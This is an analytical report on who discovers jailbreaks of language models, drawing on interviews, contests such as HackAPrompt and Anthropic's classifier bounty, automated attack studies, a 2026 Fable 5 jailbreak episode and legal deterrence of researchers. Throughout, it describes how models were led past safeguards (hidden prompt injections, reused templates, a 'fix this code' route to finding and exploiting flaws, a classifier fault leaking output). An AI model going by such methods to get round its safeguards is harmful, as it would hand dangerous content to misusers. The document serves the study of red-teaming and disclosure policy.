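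People who posted jailbreaks in online communities didn't always tell the developer. A jailbreak usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of about 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep it off public platforms and avoid detection. Academics did some of the reporting to developers. Shen and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI and four other organisations, though only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

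Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) learned more about who the finders were by interviewing them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They spoke to 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asking each one to suggest others. The interviewees' job titles included associate professor, distinguished engineer, penetration tester, artist and "inventory at a weed farm", and some interviewees were students or unemployed. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, Scale AI and several universities. Eight of the 28 had a PhD.

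Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly for enjoyment or out of curiosity, but a fair number could have passed an affiliation check. A Google engineer who jailbreaks a chatbot at home can put a Google address on an application form, even though she isn't acting for Google. A friend who works on a weed farm would have no such affiliation to list, even if they worked out the jailbreak together.

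Professionals also depended on the amateurs. One member of a company red team told Inie and colleagues that the team started with an academic framework, then went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Another interviewee guessed that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people. The many people who posted a single prompt probably learned from the few who posted often, so the core's influence may have been greater than its 18% share.

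Inie and colleagues interviewed people who were visible and willing to talk. That leaves out anyone who reported privately to a developer, and people with criminal aims were unlikely to volunteer. They also studied only people who write prompts by hand, which excludes automated searches like the one Zou's team ran a few months later.

A more recent survey of chatbot users in general, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), identifies 228 people who had jailbroken a chatbot. Of these, 60 (26%) were women, compared with 42% of the whole sample. Jailbreakers also reported more knowledge of chatbots than other users did, although neither age nor technical confidence reliably predicted who would jailbreak. Common motives were testing boundaries, entertainment and getting information that the chatbot refused to give. These motives resemble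 those in the 2023 interviews, but the people in the survey may not have found the jailbreaks they used, since a user can jailbreak a chatbot by pasting in a prompt that somebody else wrote.

### Two jailbreaks of Fable 5

In June 2026, Pliny and a team at Amazon both claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in the same week. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch.

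Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny announced on X that the model was "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of its answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour.

Anthropic disputed the evidence as well as the claim that this was a true jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Pliny need not have faked anything, because Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a user might mistake one model's answer for the other's. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and said it found no case in which someone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. These claims come from a company with a product to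 defend, but screenshots are also weak evidence.

Amazon's researchers wrote a report after giving Fable 5 some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted, according to a review by Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, that Willison quotes. The model refused to check the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the repairs, partly by hand, into scripts that tested the patches. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

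It isn't clear how the report reached the government. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with Amazon, wrote that the company promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports instead that Amazon called officials that Thursday night specifically to share the report, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the episode is harder to explain as an attack on a rival.

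The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The export-control letter arrived that evening. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut everyone off. Willison's script, which queried Fable 5 about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

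Many security experts thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had given the report to review, said the company wasn't paying her. She argued that defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They noted that several other models could review code in a similar way.

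Anthropic then tested that point and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all of which it considered less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the test. Moussouris and the signatories had also reached much the same view. If they are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get.

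Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the problem would only make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 returned to users the next day.

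Anthropic at first dismissed Amazon's jailbreak much as it had dismissed Pliny's. It told the administration that Amazon's jailbreak was simple, that other models allowed the same thing, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. But Amazon's report led to a shutdown and a new classifier, while Pliny's screenshots led to a statement from a spokesperson.

Amazon's standing surely helped. Sacks stressed that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible, trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and Amazon's chief executive talks to the White House, which few hobbyists can do. Amazon had also written down a method that other people could check, which Pliny had not done. An unaffiliated finder could do that too, so the contrast between the two cases doesn't prove that officials would have ignored the same report from a hobbyist.

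### What fame leaves out

At the end of June, Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, including the one that took the model offline. The company defines minor jailbreaks as those that unlock requests it blocks only as a precaution, and distinguishes them from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. Outsiders may disagree with that ranking, but the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline is clearly known more for the government's reaction than for anything the model produced.

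A jailbreak can also work on almost every system, and make headlines for it, without being serious. CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked with nearly identical wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and other systems, and rated both as low in severity on their own.

Developers' own findings are mostly missing from the public record. Anthropic wants to find major jailbreaks first, along with its safety partners, and fix them before anyone can misuse them. When that works, outsiders have no reason to hear about the jailbreak. Many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo are exceptions that two companies chose to publish. Any list of famous jailbreaks therefore undercounts insiders, perhaps badly, and misses outsiders who report privately.

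The hobbyists' reputation also depends partly on when they earned it. When walkerspider wrote DAN in an hour, he mostly had to get past a model's safety training. Anthropic says its classifiers now make successful jailbreaks of Fable 5 costly and laborious. That could favour teams with money and automated tools or the few individuals with unusual skill, and the jailbreaks of 2023 are poor evidence for either.

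Finally, affiliations change. Walkerspider and Albert were both students, so a rule requiring only a university e-mail address might have admitted them, while one requiring a research post would have excluded them. Neither was acting for a university when he wrote his jailbreaks. Albert later joined Anthropic, as did Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the adversarial suffix paper, who was reportedly among the staff Anthropic sent to the Commerce Department over Fable 5. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said he wanted to be hired to do this work. Each time a company hires a gifted outsider, the remaining unaffiliated group looks slightly less productive, even though the hire came from that group.

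## Who finds most when everyone attacks the same system?

Luck affects contest results less than it affects which jailbreaks become famous, because all entrants attack the same systems under the same scoring rules. Contest results suggest that a large group finds more jailbreaks than its best member does, so turning people away can reduce the number found even if the best finders stay. It is still unknown whether unaffiliated entrants outperform the rest, because published results seldom separate entrants by employer.

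### The contests and what they measured

The HackAPrompt competition ran in May and June 2023 against models that are now long out of date. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 entrants from over 50 countries wrote more than 600,000 prompts, competing for $37,500. Each of the ten challenges gave a language model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and entrants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. This is prompt injection, where an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions to the model. It is closely related to jailbreaking, but the organisers deliberately chose harmless targets, so entrants did not have to get anything dangerous past a safeguard.

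Entrants solved nine challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. The overall success rate was 7.7% for the 560,161 prompts that people tried on the contest's practice page and 83.2% for the 41,596 that they chose to submit.

After those first days, people competed largely on length, because shorter prompts earned more points. The winning team cut its answer to the ninth challenge from thousands of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to 227. The final ranking therefore reflects patience in trimming prompts as well as skill in finding them.

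*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a larger contest, which the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. People anywhere in the world could enter, and the prizes totalled $171,800. Almost 2,000 entrants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, including a medical clerk with access to patient records. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, an average of about 900 attempts and 31 successes per person, though a few entrants may have produced most of the successes. Every model eventually broke its rules on every type of behaviour tested.

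Much of this was prompt injection too. Entrants who hid instructions in material the model would read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for those who chatted with it directly. Direct chats aimed at getting forbidden content, the closest thing to an ordinary jailbreak, succeeded 4.8% of the time.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a much harder test, a bounty that Anthropic ran on HackerOne for an early version of its safety classifiers. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them, including experienced red teamers, and about 183 actively took part. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each, though the total could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

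Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. No one got all ten answered, even when Anthropic required only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When it required about as much detail as the unprotected model's answers, the best result was six.

One participant did seem to have a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then found that a fault in its set-up had let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. Sharma and colleagues don't count this against the classifier. But it would make little difference to a criminal which component failed, so the participant arguably found something as useful as the jailbreak Anthropic was looking for. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions did, so the result is weak evidence of how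 well a product would resist attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used a contest to test published defences against prompt injection. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 across 40 challenges. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place.

A contest's average success rate is a poor measure of its entrants' skill. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an unprotected Gemini model and 23.8% against the same model with a filter in front of it. The filter probably didn't make the model easier to attack. Different people may have attempted the two versions, or the same people may have practised on one before trying the other.

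| Contest | Who took part | Effort | Result | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 people, open worldwide | Over 600,000 prompts | Nine of ten challenges solved | Four winners named with their universities |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty | 405 invited, about 183 active | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak | Experienced red teamers among those invited |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people, open worldwide | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes | Totals cover all entrants together |
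| Nasr and colleagues' contest, 2025 | Over 500 people | 40 challenges | Every challenge beaten | No personally identifiable data collected |

### How much depends on the best entrants

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated attack on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, but only three people attempted all 29. The best of those three succeeded on 75%, or about 22.

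A developer who had heard only from that one person would have missed about seven working attacks, a quarter of the total. Other people found those seven, possibly including some who entered only a few challenges and ranked low. Most of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected also came from outside the persistent core.

If a rule had excluded the best entrant instead, between zero and 22 scenarios would have gone unsolved, depending on how many of that entrant's 22 someone else also solved. The published percentages don't show this overlap. It was probably large, since up to a few hundred people tried each scenario, but a large number of successful attacks doesn't prove it. For example, a handful of people could have written most of the 265 successful attacks against one defence, because the scoring rewarded anyone who kept shortening a prompt that already worked.

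The loss from excluding people also depends on how rare the finding is. Suppose 400 people test a system and each has the same independent chance, *p*, of finding a particular jailbreak. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. A new rule then removes 200 of the testers because they have no affiliation.

| Each person's chance of finding it | Chance that someone does, with 400 people | With 200 people |
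|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 18% |

The rule makes little difference to the first jailbreak, which somebody would almost certainly have found anyway, but it cuts the chance of finding the second nearly in half. A universal jailbreak of a well-defended model is more like the second, and it is also the finding developers most want.

Anthropic turned away about 395 of the 800 applicants to its jailbreak bounty, and no participant found a universal jailbreak. Admitting the rejected applicants would have nearly doubled the small chance of finding one if they were as capable as those invited, but would have added much less if Anthropic had invited the more capable applicants.

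Real testers have unequal skills. Suppose one of the 400 is far better than everyone else. The rule's effect on what gets found then depends almost entirely on whether that person has an affiliation, and the number of other testers it excludes hardly matters. But a developer seldom knows in advance who the best tester is.

HackAPrompt produced both easy and rare findings. Several teams independently found the same extremely short solution to the second challenge, so the organisers would still have received it without any one of them. But only one team discovered a technique that Schulhoff and colleagues describe as new, and scores across the leaderboard rose sharply as others adopted it. The team that finished second worked out the idea from the length of a rival's entry and had its own version within a couple of hours. Without the original team, the others might have stayed stuck for longer.

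That spread of ideas depended on a public leaderboard. Participants in a private bounty can't discuss what they find, so a new technique helps the developer but not the other participants, who each have to discover it on their own.

A high score can also overstate what an entrant found. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that one template, with each harmful request swapped in, made three Gemini models break the rules on 58%, 50% and 45% of the behaviours tested. Someone who reused it could collect dozens of successes from one idea, and some prizes rewarded the total number of successes. From the 62,000 successes, the organisers kept 4,700 for a benchmark, taking at most five for each combination of model and behaviour. The contest's leaderboards would have rewarded Mara's 30 variations at least as much as Theo's single new technique.

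### Where the winners worked

The recorded affiliations of HackAPrompt's winners do not support the idea that the best finders are outsiders. Schulhoff and colleagues invited the winners to become co-authors, and the four who accepted listed the Technical University of Sofia, the University of Milan, New York University and the University of Arizona as their institutions. All four could probably have met a requirement for a university e-mail address.

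Four people are a tiny sample, and it isn't random because the second-placed team couldn't become co-authors due to a conflict of interest. Academic papers also list an institution for each author, so a winner who studied part-time and worked in a shop would appear under the university. The affiliations don't show whether the four were students or staff, or whether any of them entered on a university's behalf. If they entered in their own time, they were in the same position as a Google engineer who jailbreaks chatbots at home.

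The winning team credited its success to "diverse backgrounds and thought processes", which is a reason for a developer to admit different sorts of people but doesn't show which sorts.

Even less is known about the entrants in the later contests. Nasr and colleagues collected no personally identifiable data and anonymised their results before analysing them, which protected the entrants but made it impossible to compare hobbyists with professionals. Most of the prompts from HackAPrompt are also anonymous. The Gray Swan contest's organisers call the entrants experts in one place and a global community of security researchers in another, but those labels could cover a company's red team or a talented teenager.

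### People and programs

Automated attacks could make individual finders less important, whoever employs them. If a company can find as many jailbreaks as it needs by running a program overnight, it loses little by excluding hobbyists.

Nasr and colleagues' program used a Gemini model to rewrite earlier attack attempts, had another model score the results, and then built on the most promising ones. With up to 800 tries per scenario, it succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all of them and generally needed fewer tries, but the program beat two of the three people who attempted every scenario.

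Comparing one program with a whole crowd favors the crowd, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario independently while the program ran once. Nasr and colleagues think the program would have done better with several fresh starts. But the program also had advantages. For instance, when it attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every try, while the people didn't know a filter was there. These results suggest that a good program can already replace a typical committed entrant, but couldn't replace the group in 2025.

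Programs did even better against some defences designed to stop jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Automated attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a defence that added an optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against one that trained the model to resist harmful requests. Across 12 published defences of all kinds, the success rate exceeded 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero. No people competed in the jailbreak tests, so it's unclear how a crowd would have done, but it could have added almost no successes to those the programs had already found.

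People still seem to be better than programs at finding new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues looked through their program's successful attacks and, "at a glance", noticed no completely new strategy. The program mostly recombined methods that other people had published.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The study followed automated attackers through 24 rounds and matched each new attack with the most similar one from the round before. From the second round to the twelfth, attacks whose closest match had succeeded were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed. New attacks also resembled earlier successes 1.28 to 1.57 times as often as they would if successful and failed attacks were equally likely to be the closest match.

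The attackers tended to stay close to what had already worked, which is a sensible way to find more jailbreaks but favours variations over new ideas. The effect was moderate, though. In one condition, 13.4% of early attacks had a previous success as their closest match, compared with an expected 9.3%, so the great majority were still closest to failures. A program that moves slowly towards its old successes may still find something new.

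Automated attacks aren't limited to institutions either. HackAPrompt's second-placed team built its own testing page within a few days, then used software to carry prompts over between challenges and generate thousands of variations. It submitted 22,000 prompts to one of the models, FLAN-T5, and came first on that model's separate leaderboard. The overall winners worked almost entirely by hand, over days of trial and error, and wrote a script only to shorten their hardest answer. So in 2023 a small team could top a leaderboard with either method. Today's automated attacks need far more queries to expensive models, but anyone who can pay for those queries can run them.

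### What happens as safeguards improve

The strongest reason to expect institutions to find more jailbreaks than others is that jailbreaks now take more work. *IH-Challenge* (2026) measured this with 127 paid remote workers across the United States. They attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version further trained to prioritize the developer's instructions over conflicting ones. Each worker received base pay and could win a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a particular kind of task.

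| | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attacked | 271 | 265 |
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 |
| Tasks broken | 36.2% | 11.7% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 90 attempts for every task the workers broke on the original model and about 450 on the hardened one, so the extra training raised the number of attempts per success roughly fivefold. The time per success may have risen by more or less than that. These tasks are again closer to prompt injection than to getting weapons advice.

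Pay gave the workers a reason to keep going after dozens of failures, when a hobbyist might stop. If one participant in Anthropic's classifier bounty had won the full $15,000, that would have been about $3 for each hour the whole group worked. A salaried tester at a security company or a person who enjoys the puzzle can accept those odds, but they are much less attractive to someone who needs the money.

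Universal jailbreaks have probably become harder to find as well. The UK AI Security Institute found them in every system it tested up to the end of 2025. Before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, the Institute, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still knew of none at the end of June. The account of the Fable 5 testing is Anthropic's own, and the total hours don't show how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, because nobody has found one.

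That testing doesn't show that institutions have overtaken hobbyists. Every tester Anthropic listed was an institution or Anthropic's own staff, and none of them got the result that would have shown an advantage. The public had access to Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown.

Smaller jailbreaks may have remained easy to find. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for jailbreaks, claims that eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the launch. 0DIN gains customers if people believe new models inherit old weaknesses, and Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor. If the claim is right, though, old techniques can keep working after a developer makes its safeguards much stronger. 0DIN also expected its count to rise once access returned, because tens of thousands of researchers in its community could then try their own techniques.

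Institutions could also have an advantage in biology or chemistry expertise, because a jailbroken model's answer about pathogens is dangerous only if it is correct. A finder with no training may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct or adds anything to public sources, which was part of Anthropic's objection to Pliny's screenshots.

A bounty can largely remove that disadvantage. Anthropic wrote the ten questions and had a language model grade the answers against a list of points that a good answer should contain, so participants didn't have to be biologists or chemists to compete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version with eight questions, which counts an answer as successful if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. Someone who is very good at persuading models but knows no biology can win under those rules. Outside a bounty,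 the same person might find a jailbreak without realising how serious it was.

The later programme also asks participants how long each jailbreak took them to develop. These times come closer to measuring individual skill than a group total does, although participants may misremember or understate them. Anthropic estimates how much red teaming took place by counting only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because some participants might be using their free access for other purposes. If Anthropic also asked about employment on the submission form, it could compare how quickly affiliated and unaffiliated participants find jailbreaks of the same system.

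## Does lack of protection stop unaffiliated people from finding or reporting jailbreaks?

Lack of protection hasn't stopped the best-known unaffiliated finders, but nobody can count the people it may have kept away. Without protection, people might never start looking, avoid the most dangerous subjects, keep quiet about what they find, or publish it without telling the developer first. There is good evidence that the last two happen, although often for reasons that a promise of protection wouldn't change. The first two are mostly conjecture for hobbyists, though a survey of software security researchers suggests that legal fears make some of them abandon a target.

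### People who never start

Longpre and colleagues reported that by March 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or how many of the researchers were unaffiliated.

The exception is Reid Southen, an artist whom the paper lists as an author without an institution. He found that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and e-mail addresses make it hard to open a new account. Southen was testing for copyright problems rather than jailbreaking, but he had no employer to absorb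 the cost and still published his findings.

Pliny had an easier time. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that no provider had ever banned them, though they mentioned "my fair share of warnings". In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from what they do. The spokesperson added a caveat about users who keep violating its policies, but a hobbyist could easily have taken the statement as permission.

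These precedents matter because, as Longpre and colleagues observed, many researchers start only after seeing what happens to the first people who try. Southen's suspensions might scare newcomers off, but Pliny's warnings might reassure them. Longpre and colleagues couldn't say which effect was larger because they had heard only from people who went ahead with the research.

In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that researchers without connections to the leading labs feared losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job there. Albert's move from JailbreakChat to Anthropic suggests that jailbreaking can also help a career.

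Hobbyists may have less to fear from suspension than professionals do. A professor who runs other experiments through the same account could lose months of work, whereas someone who jailbreaks for fun might lose a $20 subscription. Hobbyists have more to fear from a lawsuit, because a university's lawyers will usually defend a professor, while a hobbyist has to find her own. Which group is more easily deterred therefore depends on which threat they take seriously, and jailbreaking is much more likely to lead to suspension than to a lawsuit.

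The best numbers on deterrence come from software security. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), invited 1,369 people from vulnerability mailing lists to take a survey, and 110 vulnerability researchers gave usable answers. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had made them decide against studying a particular target. The survey also covered four ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of time or computing power, to avoid leading people. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly about legal concerns as about the average ordinary obstacle.

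About half of the sample had feared legal action at some point, and just over half of those people had changed or dropped a project because of it. Another 22% of the sample had received legal threats, and two people had been to court as defendants. Of the 24 people who had received a threat, 12 strongly agreed that legal worries had deterred them from pursuing a target, and seven strongly disagreed.

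Only 8% of the people invited were included in the sample, and those with legal experiences to report were probably more likely to respond. The published results don't separate hobbyists from company staff. Like Longpre's contacts, all the respondents had already taken up the work. Dropping one target is also a smaller loss than giving up research, because the researcher can study something else. In AI, a nervous tester can switch to a model such as Meta's Llama 2, which runs on the tester's own computer and needs no account that a company could suspend. Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason for Llama's popularity among red teamers. The research continues after such a switch, but the developers of closed models learn less from it.

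In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park sought interviewees for a study of legal risk under US and UK law. She invited anyone who had needed to think seriously about the risks, even if nothing came of it, so the study might include some of the people who gave up early.

### Asking first

A cautious hobbyist could ask the company for permission first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how well that works by having four researchers write to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software. Two were well-known professors at different universities. The other two were independent researchers with established reputations, one in the United States and one in the EU. They sent similar letters, each asking to test a particular product, and about half mentioned the DMCA.

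| | Professors | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked | 38 | 37 |
| Companies that replied | 30 | 6 |
| Permission granted | 13 | 2 |
| Permission refused | 5 | 0 |

Most companies ignored the independent researchers. For their statistical test, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues left out 16 companies that might never have seen the request and six with which they had stopped corresponding, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Among the remaining requests, companies granted 13 of the professors' 33 and 2 of the independent researchers' 20, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028).

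The gap is large, but it's hard to say how much of it came from affiliation. There were only four requesters, and the professors had more than 150 papers between them, so some companies may have recognised their names. By chance, 15 of the 33 companies the professors wrote to had a published policy on reporting flaws, compared with 3 of the 20 the independents wrote to. Companies with such a policy seemed more likely to say yes, though that could also have been chance. The American independent sent no follow-up letters by post, but this probably mattered little, since those letters brought the professors only four extra replies.

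Academics can fear retaliation too. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part in the experiment and then withdrew. Two of the three feared retaliation from the companies, so at least one of those two was an academic.

AI developers in 2026 differ from the makers of printers and smart toys in 2017, and several of them publish a form or an address for jailbreak reports. But Anthropic still doesn't reply individually to people it turns down for research credits. Longpre and colleagues described the result as a choice between waiting for an access programme that may never answer and breaking the rules. The companies' silence therefore deters careful people, who wait and may never start, more than people who don't care about the rules and start straight away.

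### People who avoid the worst subjects

Someone who fears suspension can also keep testing but pick milder subjects. Longpre and colleagues thought researchers might study harmless-looking prompts instead of dangerous ones, or stick to text because images are more shocking. They based this on informal conversations and gave no examples.

Unaffiliated testers do have some reason to avoid alarming subjects. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts lists sexual content, violence, self-harm and scams among the common violations, and a thorough tester would have to try all of them. But the hobbyists who became known for jailbreaking did not avoid such subjects. Pliny got models to explain how to make methamphetamine, and a JailbreakChat user sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for a petrol bomb.

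Those testers are the bold ones, and a petrol bomb is much less dangerous than a pathogen. Other testers may well keep to milder material, but they could do so for reasons other than protecting their accounts. For example, they may worry about the criminal law, lack expertise or not want to read detailed descriptions of self-harm.

Company programmes, by contrast, steer accepted applicants towards testing for some of the most serious harms. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's bounty also concentrates on biology. Any gap in testing for these harms is therefore more likely to be among people who were rejected or never applied. A developer could look for this gap by comparing what the same testers attack before and after it authorises their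 accounts.

### People who find a jailbreak and keep quiet

Some software researchers have withheld their findings out of fear. One respondent told Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", and another had destroyed their own notes. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes a later interview study in which some researchers reported flaws through intermediaries and others never disclosed them publicly. They wanted to limit their legal risk and also worried about harm to third parties and to their own reputations.

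People also keep jailbreaks secret for reasons other than fear. The Discord users who kept one family of prompts off public platforms apparently wanted the prompts to keep working, and a safe harbor would give people like that no reason to report.

Dave Kuszmar, by contrast, tried to report the Time Bandit jailbreak after discovering it in November 2024. SC Media reports that his attempts to contact OpenAI directly were unsuccessful. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, according to the heise online article *ChatGPT*. He thought the flaw was too sensitive to submit there, and he got no help from the FBI or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Bugcrowd may have been the wrong place anyway, since OpenAI tells people in its current rules not to report jailbreaks there.

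The news site BleepingComputer then wrote to OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf in December and got no response. BleepingComputer says, in an account reposted by Digitpatrox, that it sent him to CERT/CC, which reached the company through its reporting platform. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published its notice 45 days later. When CERT/CC staff tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating the usage policies and then answered it anyway. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing it.

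OpenAI's reporting channel failed Kuszmar, and a legal promise would not have got his messages answered. His lack of standing doesn't seem to explain the failure, since a news organisation did no better, and Shen and colleagues had also received few quick replies despite using a research centre's name.

The experience also didn't deter Kuszmar. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), published that April, covers one jailbreak from him and another from Jacob Liddle. CERT/CC lists a personal e-mail address for Kuszmar and a university address for Liddle, so it seems to have accepted reports with little regard for affiliation. Several of the affected companies changed their systems in response.

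Kuszmar was unusually persistent. He spent weeks on a report without any offer of payment, and a less patient person would have given up after the first unanswered message. Developers therefore probably miss some reports from hobbyists. Nobody knows how many of those reports they would gain by offering protection and how many by replying to messages.

### People who publish first

Hobbyists often publish jailbreaks before the developer can fix the flaw, as with DAN and Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak. There is little sign that the finders did this because private reporting felt unsafe. Pliny told VentureBeat that finding a jailbreak was a personal victory over the companies' researchers and resources, and that publishing one was a public service.

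Academics post jailbreaks publicly too, for reasons that joining a university doesn't remove. Longpre said in his talk that some had told him they wanted to post on Twitter before a rival published the same attack. They might also struggle to report privately if an attack works on many models, because they have to find a contact at each company and may not know which companies' products are affected.

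Fear of legal action does seem to push some people to publish anonymously. Respondents to the 2017 survey described releasing information anonymously, and one had given it to a journalist. Another said a legal threat "was meant to scare me into shutting up" but had the opposite effect. A believable promise not to sue might have persuaded researchers like these to go to the company first.

Sharing jailbreaks publicly has become riskier. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreak community without warning, citing a rule that usually covers interference with the site's normal use. X's new terms, in force from 15 January 2026, explicitly forbid "jailbreaking". The terms evidently didn't silence Pliny, the most visible finder, who was still posting about Fable 5 on X that June. Less famous finders may move to private chat groups, where developers are less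 likely to see their prompts.

### Do pseudonymous finders want protection?

Pliny has carried on jailbreaking without protection, but this is weak evidence that hobbyists don't need it. Pliny is famous, companies had been in touch to say they were impressed, and a ban would make news. Little-known hobbyists can't count on the same tolerance. Asked about legal action, Pliny thought "a reasonable amount of concern" was wise but found it hard to know what to be concerned about, since there were no clear laws on jailbreaking. Repeated warnings would worry most people more than that.

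A better version of the reply is that such finders would accept protection, but on terms that companies reject. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) says Pliny turned down Anthropic's jailbreak challenge and leads BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency and open-source AI security". But VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic opened a public demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons to get past, Pliny took part and advanced through several levels because of a fault in the interface. Pliny also did some red teaming under contract. Pliny therefore seems to object to closed results rather than to working with companies.

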